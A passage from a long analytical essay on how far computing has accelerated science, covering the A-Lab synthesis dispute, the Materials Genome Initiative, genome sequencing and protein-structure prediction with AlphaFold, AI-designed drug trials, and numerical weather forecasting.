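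They did accept that the compositions were mostly credible, and they thought there must be some strikingly new compounds among the nearly 400,000. Looking at 250 entries and ten random ones cannot show how many there are. But the symmetry counts cover the whole list, and they make it very likely that a large share of the "new" crystals are ordered versions of mixtures that chemists already know.

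### The A-Lab dispute

With so many compounds predicted, making them became the slow part. Gregoire (2019), in *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery*, had already called synthesis a primary bottleneck. A group at Berkeley built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to speed up synthesis.

For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make it, and another program picks a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure its X-ray diffraction pattern. Software uses the pattern to identify the compounds in the product. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the system tries different starting powders, chosen to avoid reactions that failed before.

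Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace, a laboratory could make hundreds of new compounds a year.

Chemists at Princeton and University College London reanalyzed the diffraction patterns and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the predicted ordered ones. Others were mixtures of known phases, and a few were correctly identified but already in the literature. The software had checked for evidence that the target was present, but Leeman's group argued that it should also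 have checked whether known compounds explained the pattern equally well. They blamed the automated fitting of diffraction data, which they judged not yet reliable, and the practice of leaving disorder out of predictions.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley narrowed their claim of novelty, writing that they had meant materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive. The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reports 36 successes out of 57.

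The two groups still disagree about what some of the samples contain. Part of that disagreement is over definitions, since the Berkeley group counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Nobody now defends the claim of 41 new compounds in 17 days, which would have mattered most for the speed of discovery.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and only 30% of them produced their target. Of the 17 targets it never made, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow. The researchers made two of these by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to a higher temperature. Only three failures came from errors in the calculations. In one, every attempt at La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV above the hull. Synthesis problems therefore stopped more targets than DFT errors did, at least if a disordered version of a predicted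 compound counts as a success. A stricter rule would have counted many of the successes as failures of prediction.

### How often predicted compounds form

Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, used a stricter rule. They took 34 three-element compounds that the databases listed on or very close to the hull, melted the elements together with an electric arc, and checked each X-ray pattern against both ordered and disordered models. Eight formed a predicted structure or a close relative with the same composition. Three of the eight were already in the literature but not flagged as known in the databases. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new.

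Their paper also lists earlier tests. Gautier and colleagues searched a single family of compounds with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. Narayan and colleagues looked for sulfides and selenides in systems with no known three-element compound. Prein and colleagues took their targets from databases.

| Test | Targets tried | Formed | What counted, and what was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Ordered structures at compositions not reported before |
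| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | None |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 57 | 36 | Disordered versions count; no claim of novelty to science |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven already reported |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Includes close relatives; three already reported |

The success rates range from zero to 94%, so a single overall rate would mean little. Gautier's group did best, and its targets had two advantages. Chemists understood the family well, and the six purest products were at least 130 meV below the computed hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida. With a margin that large, an error of 20 meV would not change the prediction that a compound is stable.

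The Florida group found a way to improve the odds that a target would form as predicted, with little extra work. A published model estimates how likely a compound is to be disordered from its formula alone. None of the 14 targets with a probability above one half formed as predicted. The group then kept only targets that had a probability below 0.2, lay below the OQMD hull and had a structure that would not distort spontaneously. Eleven targets passed, and eight of them formed. None of the other 23 did. The group worked out these criteria on the same 34 compounds, so they will probably separate successes from failures less well on a new set, but there is a clear physical reason for the disorder filter.

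### Automated laboratories since the A-Lab

Robots have done best where the chemistry happens in liquids. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that glow in a colour set by their size and composition. Rainbow tuned their brightness and colour purity for six target colours, then scaled up the synthesis 30-fold. It was improving a known kind of material, where every run gives a number to optimise and a failed run takes little time.

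Powders and metals are slower to work with. A robot has to mill and weigh solids that differ in hardness and flow, and atoms move slowly through a solid even when it is hot. In Florida, melting a sample took three to five bursts of at most 30 seconds each, while annealing it (holding it hot so that the atoms could settle) took a week at 1000 °C. More furnaces would let a laboratory anneal more samples at once, but each sample would still take a week. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes connecting generative models to automated laboratories at scale as an open challenge, and singles out high temperatures and multi-step processes as difficult.

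Reading the diffraction patterns also still takes human judgment. Di Gianluca's team first identified the phases by hand, then had Anthropic's Claude models write analysis code and run fits. The researchers chose every final structure themselves.

### The Materials Genome Initiative

The White House launched the Materials Genome Initiative in 2011 to get new materials from the first idea into commercial use "at least twice as fast as possible today" and for much less money. Researchers would combine computation, data and experiment instead of relying on trial and error. By 2023, federal agencies had invested more than $1 billion in the initiative, according to the National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023). The National Science Foundation planned $22 million of awards in 2015 and $40 million in 2021 through DMREF, its programme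 within the initiative.

Nobody had measured how fast "today" was. Times differ between materials, uses and industries, and each industry counted them in its own way. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) admitted, five years into the initiative, that progress towards its goal was hard to measure without that starting point. NIST, the American standards agency, proposed to divide every project into four stages with fixed end points:

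- Design runs from the decision to seek a new material to the choice of candidate compositions.
- Development covers synthesis in the laboratory and pilot plant, and ends with a composition and method ready for commercial scale.
- Manufacturing covers production trials, and ends with a final process and agreed specifications.
- Deployment ends when a complete product first uses the material commercially.

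An agency with dates for each end point could have compared projects begun before and after 2011. But NIST's framework described what to time and included no times. NIST also doubted one of the initiative's main ideas for saving time, letting design, engineering and manufacturing overlap, because in real cases these stages mostly happened one after another.

The National Academies' review credited DMREF with groundbreaking research and with changing how universities train materials scientists. In one project it describes, a machine-learning model trained on measurements of about 750 polymers predicted how gases would pass through 11,000 others. Chemists made two of the polymers predicted to perform best, and both separated carbon dioxide from methane better than the previous limit for such membranes. But the review's key findings don't include any measurement of whether the time from laboratory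 to market changed. The review urged the programme to work more closely with industry to reach its goal of doubling the speed of development.

Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, reviewed the initiative from inside the government. They say its methods can greatly speed up development and have worked best where both the theory and the software were already mature. Their main example is metals, where engineers have spent 50 years improving CALPHAD, a way of computing which phases an alloy will form. Starting close to a known alloy also helps. For polymers, good models are often missing. Even for metals, the CALPHAD databases cover only some of the possible alloys, and Friedersdorf and Warren call filling those gaps with new measurements "the critical bottleneck". Researchers get little credit for publishing data, which keeps the gaps open longer. Small firms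 often lack the money and expertise to use the methods.

After more than a decade, there is good evidence of better tools and some quick projects, but no measurement shows whether the initiative halved development time. Two insiders who had good reason to cite such a measurement did not cite one.

### What halving the time would require

Amdahl's law can help judge the goal of halving development time, even without measured stage lengths. The National Academies estimate that a research result usually takes 10 to 20 years or more to reach use. If it takes 20 years and computing speeds up only the design stage, a tenfold speedup can halve the total only if design originally took at least 56% of the time (0.5/0.9), or about 11 years. Even if computing made design instantaneous, design would need to have originally taken at least 10 years.

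That seems too long for most materials. The initiative's founding document used the lithium-ion battery as its example of slow development. The battery took about 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. Those years began after the concept existed, so finding it sooner would not have shortened them, though a faster search for better electrodes might have.

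If NIST's four stages each took five years, a tenfold faster design stage would save four and a half years. To halve the total, the other three stages would have to shrink from 15 years to nine and a half, which means going about 1.6 times faster. Computing can help there too, for example by predicting how an alloy will behave in casting or by sending fewer bad candidates to the pilot plant. Screening as GNoME does it contributes little to those stages, because a crystal's position relative to the hull doesn't indicate how much a ton of it would cost to make.

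The computed materials that did reach the market came from design work rather than screening. NIST's two case studies were Ferrium M54, a high-performance steel, and Gorilla Glass 3, a tough glass for screens, both in commercial use by the time NIST reported in January 2016. Both projects began with a targeted design based on existing knowledge, so NIST renamed the first stage from "discovery" to "design". Friedersdorf and Warren add new alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for US Mint coins, which they say took a fraction of the usual time, though they give no dates. A hull calculation would have been of limited use for the steel, whose strength depends heavily on heat treatment, and a list of crystals like GNoME's could not have included the glass, which is not a crystal.

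## Measured data as the driver of genomics and protein structure prediction

Materials scientists can now predict crystals much faster than laboratories can make them. Biologists have mostly had the opposite problem. A mouse's genome has to be measured because no program can work it out from the laws of physics, and since 2008 the measuring instruments have improved faster than the computers that process their output. Computing has still done a great deal for biology, especially by predicting the shapes of proteins, but those predictions relied on half a century of laboratory measurements.

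### Sequencing costs and the growth of archives

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical units of DNA, which come in four kinds. Since 2001, NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute, has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to read a genome of that size. The cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures. That is a 190,000-fold drop in about 20 years. Computing power that doubles every two years, as Moore's law is usually stated, grows about 1,000-fold in that time.

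The two trends separated in January 2008, when the centres replaced their Sanger sequencing instruments with ones that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Most of the new fragments were only 75–150 bases long, compared with 500–600 for Sanger sequencing. Shorter fragments are harder to put in order, so the centres had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six, but the cost still fell steeply.

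NHGRI's figures cover staff, chemicals, instruments and initial data processing, but leave out much of the work that computers do, including assembling the fragments, comparing them with other sequences and interpreting the result. In its figures since 2008, NHGRI also assumes that a program can align the fragments to an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling a new species' genome from scratch. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a $60 human genome, though that is the seller's own figure.

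Public archives grew as the cost of sequencing fell. The Sequence Read Archive, the main public store of raw sequence fragments, added 25.6 petabases (25.6 × 10¹⁵ bases) between 2012 and 2021, according to *Essential nucleic acid omics*. GenBank, which stores assembled sequences, doubled about every two years from 2013 to 2024. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* reports that the European counterpart of these archives held more than 37 million sets of raw fragments by 2025.

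### How programs compare sequences

Biologists usually get their first clue to what a new gene or protein does by finding a known relative. To find one, a program aligns two sequences, placing them side by side and inserting gaps so that as many letters as possible match. Checking every possible alignment would take far too long, but a method called dynamic programming, which biologists adopted in 1970, finds the best one by building it up from shorter pieces. Let F(i, j) be the best score for the first i letters of sequence a and the first j letters of sequence b. The alignment must end with either a pair of letters or a letter facing a gap, so

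F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), F(i−1, j) − g, F(i, j−1) − g }

where s is the score for pairing two letters and g is the penalty for a gap. Suppose that a match scores 1 and that a mismatch or a gap costs 1. To align GATTACA with GATCA, the program fills in a table of 7 × 5 = 35 cells and finds a best score of 3, from five matches and two gaps.

The running time is proportional to the product of the two lengths. This is fast enough for comparing two proteins, but too slow for searching a large database. Comparing one protein of 300 letters with 200 million others of about 350 letters each means filling in 2.1 × 10¹³ cells. A processor that filled in 10 billion cells per second would take 35 minutes. Comparing all 200 million with each other would take it almost 8,000 years.

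BLAST, a program released in 1990, avoids most of this work by looking for short words that two sequences share and aligning the sequences only around those words. For DNA, a common word length is 11 letters. If two related sequences agree at 80% of their positions, and the differences fall at random, each word has a 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, chance of matching exactly. A stretch of 100 letters contains 90 such words, so about eight should match, and BLAST will probably find the relationship. If the sequences agree at only 60% of positions, the expected number is 0.3, and BLAST will usually miss a relative that dynamic programming might have found. For proteins, BLAST also accepts words that are similar but not identical, which recovers some of the distant relatives.

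Newer programs build an index in advance that lists which datasets contain each short word, so they don't have to scan the archive for every search. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* describes MetaGraph, which compressed almost 5 petabases of public data by a factor of about 300 on average. Logan-Search, another index, uses words of 31 letters. When two sequences agree at 80% of their letters, only about one in a thousand of these words matches exactly, so this kind of index is good at finding near copies but bad at finding distant relatives.

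### When computing became scarce

Computing became the scarcer input after 2008. A laboratory that spent equal sums on sequencing and computing would have had over 100 times as much sequence data per unit of computing in 2022 as in 2001. By 2010 the bioinformatician Lincoln Stein was arguing that genome researchers should move their analysis to rented cloud computers.

The *Logan* project assembled the entire Sequence Read Archive as it stood in December 2023, about 27.3 million datasets, in about 30 hours. It used up to 2.18 million processor cores at once, and a single core would have needed up to about 7,500 years. Unlike the steps of a lattice QCD simulation, the datasets do not depend on each other, so researchers can finish sooner by renting more machines.

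The other response was to keep less data in the databases that people search. Most new sequences are nearly identical to old ones, and Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, explain that these duplicates add little information but slow down BLAST searches and take a lot of computation to process. UniProt, the main public database of proteins, had about 246 million entries in 2024, and its managers decided to keep mainly those from one or a few representative genomes per species. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 200 million entries as of January 2026, with another 59 million marked for removal. The deleted entries remain in a separate archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder worry most about archaea, single-celled organisms that researchers often know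 only from DNA in soil or hot springs. UniProt is keeping only 22.6% of the archaeal entries they counted.

A lack of computing delayed genomics much less than it delayed lattice QCD, because shortcuts, rented machines and pruning worked well enough. Finding out what the sequences do was a harder problem than the lack of computing.

### The annotation gap

As of January 2026, experts had reviewed about 570,000 (0.3%) of the 200 million proteins in UniProt. Even fewer proteins have experimental support for their function, because reviewers also accept computed predictions. Bateman and colleagues report that about 28.3 million UniProt entries listed a chemical reaction involving the protein. Experts had reviewed fewer than 1% of these entries. For the rest, a program had usually identified the protein's family and copied the annotation from a studied relative.

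Machine learning extends this copying. A Google language model called ProtNLM has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". Without laboratory tests, it is hard to know how many of the names are right. When UniProt invited outside groups to predict which proteins bind metals, every entry contained many false positives. A broader contest to predict protein functions went better.

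Even well-known proteins can have undiscovered functions. Biochemists knew BLVRB as an enzyme that helps break down haem, the red pigment in blood, in the fetal liver. They recently found that it also attaches a nitrogen-containing group to other proteins and so blocks insulin's signal. Researchers relying on sequence comparison would have assigned the first function to BLVRB's relatives and missed the second.

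Meanwhile, sequencing keeps adding proteins unlike any known protein. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder cite a survey of DNA from environmental samples that found 1.17 billion protein sequences with no detectable similarity to about 100,000 reference genomes or to a standard catalogue of protein families. Laboratories have no studied relatives of these proteins to copy from, however much computing they have.

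### Folding proteins from physics

A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only when it folds into the right shape. Sequencing DNA reveals the order of the amino acids but not the shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possible one. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying 10¹³ of them per second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds or less because the forces between their atoms guide them.

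One way to find the shape is to simulate those forces. The simulation uses a later form of Alder and Wainwright's molecular dynamics, with realistic atoms in water instead of hard spheres. It must move the atoms in steps of about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so following a protein for one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so extra processors help only if they make each step faster.

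D. E. Shaw Research, a private company in New York, built a computer called Anton solely for this task. Its chips calculate the forces between pairs of atoms directly in hardware, and when it began running in 2008 it was about 100 times as fast as general-purpose supercomputers. In 2010 the company reported simulating one millisecond of a small protein's motion. The next year it reported that 12 simulated proteins had folded into shapes close to the measured ones. The results were an impressive validation of the physics, but the 12 proteins folded unusually fast and had only 10 to 80 amino acids, while many human proteins have several hundred.

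Anton's next test showed that longer simulations were not enough to correct rough protein models. D. E. Shaw Research started from rough models of 24 proteins and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as earlier attempts, but most drifted further from the correct shapes. Simulations that began from the correct shapes tended to drift too, so the company concluded that the main limitation was the force field, the set of approximate formulas for the forces between atoms. This was approximation error again, which a faster computer would not have reduced.

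### CASP and AlphaFold 2

The other route was to learn from shapes that laboratories had already measured. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. Organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. They score each prediction by

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres) of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The organisers had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

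*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that the winners' average score rarely passed 40 until 2016. Google DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and averaged nearly 60. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90. Neil Thompson and colleagues found by regression that accuracy had also risen with computing power. However, computers did not suddenly become faster between 2016 and 2020.

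AlphaFold 2 uses both measured sequences and measured structures. It first aligns a protein's sequence with related sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a mutation in the other advantageous, so positions that change together across species are probably close to each other. DeepMind trained a neural network to turn these patterns into coordinates, using about 170,000 measured structures as examples. The network performs nearly as well when DeepMind withholds the known structures of a protein's close relatives.

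Those examples came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive started in the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there before publishing. The archive now has about 250,000 entries, including around 130,000 unique proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that solving one structure takes months to years and costs roughly $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, replacing the 170,000 training structures would cost about $17 billion, and replacing today's whole archive about $25 billion. Both figures are rough, because many entries show the same protein with a different molecule attached, which takes less work than a new protein, while difficult proteins can cost far more than $100,000.

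By comparison, training the final network took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Even with far more computing power, DeepMind would have had almost nothing to train it on without the PDB.

AlphaFold's output is also narrower than Anton's. It normally gives a protein's default shape, whereas a simulation shows how the protein moves. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 measured structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. Biologists often want to know what shape a protein takes when it binds a drug or sits in a membrane, and they still measure this experimentally.

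### What AlphaFold changed in laboratories

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimentally measured structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. The rate of deposits barely changed after the release, which suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. Experimenters were not only finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits late in that period used data collected after the release.

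Crystallographers changed how they worked after AlphaFold. They send X-rays through a protein crystal, but the pattern they record lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein's shape. The easiest remedy, called molecular replacement, supplies the missing information from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, laboratories used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no similar structure in the archive than for proteins that had one. By early 2024 the difference was under ten points, and more than half of the molecular replacements for proteins without a similar structure started from an AlphaFold prediction. The timing and the reported starting models make it very likely that AlphaFold caused the change. But a prediction helps only at the end of a project, after researchers have grown the crystal and taken it to an X-ray source.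 This may partly explain why the total did not rise.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's *AI in Science* (2025) seems to contradict the flat total. They matched researchers with similar earlier careers and found that those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Their publications rose by only 2.5%. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Matching also cannot rule out that researchers took up AlphaFold because they were about to study more proteins anyway.

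The two findings can both be true. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised the number of structures from those papers by 45%, the total would have been only about 7% higher than without it. A rise that small would be easy to miss in a series that spans the pandemic.

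AlphaFold's effect on which proteins people study is clearer. Hill and Stein compared about 547,000 proteins before and after the release. About 8% already had a measured structure and gained little from a prediction, so they served as the control group. Research papers on the other proteins, excluding papers that report structures, increased by 16–25% relative to the control group, and by 35–40% in 2024. Proteins in the control group started with at least nine times as many papers on average, but the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. The comparison cannot show whether total research grew or scientists moved from one group to the other.

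Sun and colleagues found a similar shift by another method. The share of experimental projects on novel proteins had been declining by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions.

For example, Andrea Pauli's group knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that three sperm proteins, one of them with no known role in reproduction, join together to bind Bouncer. The group still needed laboratory experiments to test this hypothesis, and they confirmed it.

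Hill and Stein also counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, an early step in finding a drug, and saw no increase for the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise, though, and companies keep much of this work secret. Hill and Stein suggest that drug companies have little use for a structure until biologists have shown that the protein matters in a disease. A shortage of promising targets is probably not the reason, since approved drugs act on only about 15% of an estimated 4,500 suitable human proteins. If Hill and Stein are right, the extra basic research may lead to more drug projects later.

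### Eroom's law

Drug development became less productive in the decades before AlphaFold appeared, even though its tools improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, chemists learned to test huge numbers of compounds, and genetic sequences and protein structures became far easier to obtain.

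Scannell's group offered several explanations for the decline. A new drug has to improve on older ones that already work well, and regulators have become more cautious after each safety problem. The group also argued that companies had relied too heavily on testing many molecules against a single protein, which finds molecules that bind to it but shows little about whether they will help patients. If this is right, a faster search for molecules speeds up a stage that was not the bottleneck. Scannell and others reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010, too early for AlphaFold to have contributed.

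Most drug candidates fail during human trials. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), only about 12% win approval, a share that has changed little in decades, and the industry spends about $140 billion a year on the trials.

### Trial results for drugs designed with AI

The best-documented example of a speed-up is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. The project went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months. Singh (2026) estimates in *AI in drug discovery* that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. In 2025 Insilico published a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, in which lung capacity improved more at higher doses. That is encouraging, but 71 patients are too few to establish that the drug works.

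The larger test, Phase III, is under way. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks each, at 47 sites in China, and should run until the end of 2029. It will therefore last about twice as long as the 18 months it took to find the candidate.

We can estimate the overall gain with Amdahl's law. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If it takes 12, and AI cuts four years of early work to 18 months, the total falls to nine and a half years, which is about 1.3 times faster. Even if the early work took no time, the other stages would still take eight years.

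A higher success rate could matter more than speed. City News Service describes a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, well above the industry average, but only 40% passed Phase II, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a larger difference in Phase II, with 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advancing, compared with 29% across the industry. If that difference were real and success rates in the other phases stayed the same, the overall approval rate would rise from 12% to about 19%, and companies would need five or six candidates for each approved drug instead of eight.

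There is not yet enough evidence to believe that AI-developed drugs succeed more often in clinical trials. With 20 drugs, for example, a success rate of 45% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a gap of 16 points could easily be chance. Companies that use AI may also choose easier diseases. Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

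As of October 2026, American regulators had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. At least two earlier AI candidates have failed, one in Phase I and one in Phase IIa.

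### Whether trials still set the pace

There is a good case that these tools sped up research. Sequencing a human genome went from a national project to a routine test. Crystallographers can now use their easiest method on proteins where it used to fail, and biologists are studying proteins they had neglected. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes laboratories that report drastically shorter timelines, although it has an interest in telling such stories. The gain is very large when measured by cost per trial or by the number of structures available.

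How soon patients get new treatments still depends mostly on clinical trials. Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, said at a conference in Shanghai in 2026 that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Some companies are trying to build models of patients. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, shared predictions for several large trials with Reuters before the results came out and has been right about five of six. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is interesting but short. If such forecasts prove reliable, companies could drop weak candidates before spending years on them, though regulators would still require trials of the rest.

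The length of those trials depends partly on policy. When HIV was killing many people, American regulators created faster reviews. In 1995 they approved saquinavir, the first drug to block the virus's protease enzyme, six years after researchers first published the enzyme's structure. In autumn 2026 the regulators announced new measures to speed up drug trials.

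## Why computing improved weather forecasts more than climate projections

Weather centres learn within days whether their forecasts were right, and those forecasts have improved steadily since the 1980s as computers got faster. Climate models solve much the same equations on similar machines, but in 2013 climate scientists were no more certain than in 1979 about how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

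### Equations on a grid

Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by applying the known laws of physics to the current state of the atmosphere. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists these laws as the equations of fluid motion on a rotating planet, conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. A program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It calculates how these will change over the next few minutes, updates them and repeats.

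Lewis Fry Richardson tried a simplified version by hand, with little success. In 1950 a Princeton group that included von Neumann and the meteorologist Jule Charney ran the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, for days whose weather they already knew. Forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954.

A grid box 16 km wide is too coarse to represent a shower cloud 2 km across, but such clouds carry heat and water upwards and affect the whole box. Modellers therefore use parameterisations, approximate formulas that estimate the average effect of small processes such as clouds, turbulence and mountain drag from the conditions in the box. These formulas introduce errors, which more computing can reduce only if the grid becomes fine enough to represent the processes directly.

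Halving the horizontal spacing takes about eight times the computation. There are twice as many boxes in each horizontal direction, so four times as many in all, and the time step must also halve, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross more than about one box per step. If Δx is the spacing,

cost ∝ 1/Δx³

In 2015 the main model at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had two million columns of boxes 16 km wide. A ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps of ten minutes, or 2.9 billion column updates. Boxes 8 km wide would require 23 billion, eight times as many. Doubling the number of vertical layers as well would bring the total increase in computation to a factor of 16.

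Climate models need coarser grids because they simulate much longer periods. A century is about 3,650 times as long as ten days, so the computation needed for a ten-day forecast on a 16 km grid could simulate a century only on a grid of about 250 km. Climate centres can let a run take months, and many now use grid boxes about 100 km wide.

### One extra day per decade

Forecasters measure skill by comparing each forecast with what happened. A standard score uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up, because this height shows the large-scale flow of air. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal height for the place and season. Bauer and colleagues call a forecast useful if it scores above 60% and highly accurate if it scores above 80%.

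By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Scientists quoted by Big Think say a modern five-day forecast is as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, which is the same pace over a longer period.

Computing power for forecasting grew about tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold in the decade it took to extend useful forecasts by one day. Neil Thompson's group used regression to relate forecast error to computing power, but observations and methods also improved over the same years.

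Chaos also limits what more computing can do. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. If errors doubled every two days, each halving of the starting error would extend the useful forecast by only two days. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at one to two weeks for reliable forecasts of dangerous weather and about a month for large-scale patterns. Centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to estimate how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF's ensemble had 50 members in 2015, so part of the growth in computing went into measuring uncertainty instead of refining a single forecast.

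### Data assimilation and the credit for the gain

No instrument measures the whole atmosphere at once. Data assimilation combines a recent short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state. Suppose that the forecast gives 10 °C at some place, with an uncertainty of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C, with an uncertainty of 2 °C. The best estimate T minimises

J(T) = (T − 10)²/1² + (T − 12)²/2²

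The minimum is at 10.4 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.9 °C, a little better than either source alone.

A weather centre does this for the whole globe, with about ten million observations a day. In a method called 4D-Var, the program runs the forecast model repeatedly to look for a state that fits both the earlier forecast and all the observations over several hours. At ECMWF, it runs the model about 100 times over a 12-hour window. Satellites measure radiation rather than temperature, so the program also calculates the radiation the model's atmosphere would give off and compares it with the satellite's reading. ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in 1997, after more than ten years of development. Soon afterwards, forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, became almost as good as those for the northern hemisphere.

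Credit for the improvement in forecasts is hard to divide because a better model also improves data assimilation, which then improves the next forecast. ECMWF can isolate the effect of new observations with a "frozen" system, which makes forecasts for past decades with one unchanged version of the model. Any trend in its accuracy must come from the observations or from the weather itself. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) used this method and attributed most of the gain to a better model, including its resolution, and a large part to better starting states around 2000. Extra observations contributed less. But the frozen record began after weather satellites arrived, so the comparison misses their initial effect.

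In *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (2019), Magnusson, Chen and colleagues ran an experimental American model from two estimates of the atmosphere's starting state, one from ECMWF and one from the American weather service. Five to seven days ahead, the American model with ECMWF's starting data was about as accurate across each hemisphere as ECMWF's own forecast. Both were more accurate than forecasts that started from the American data. Changing the starting data therefore mattered more than changing the model, though ECMWF's model had helped produce the European data.

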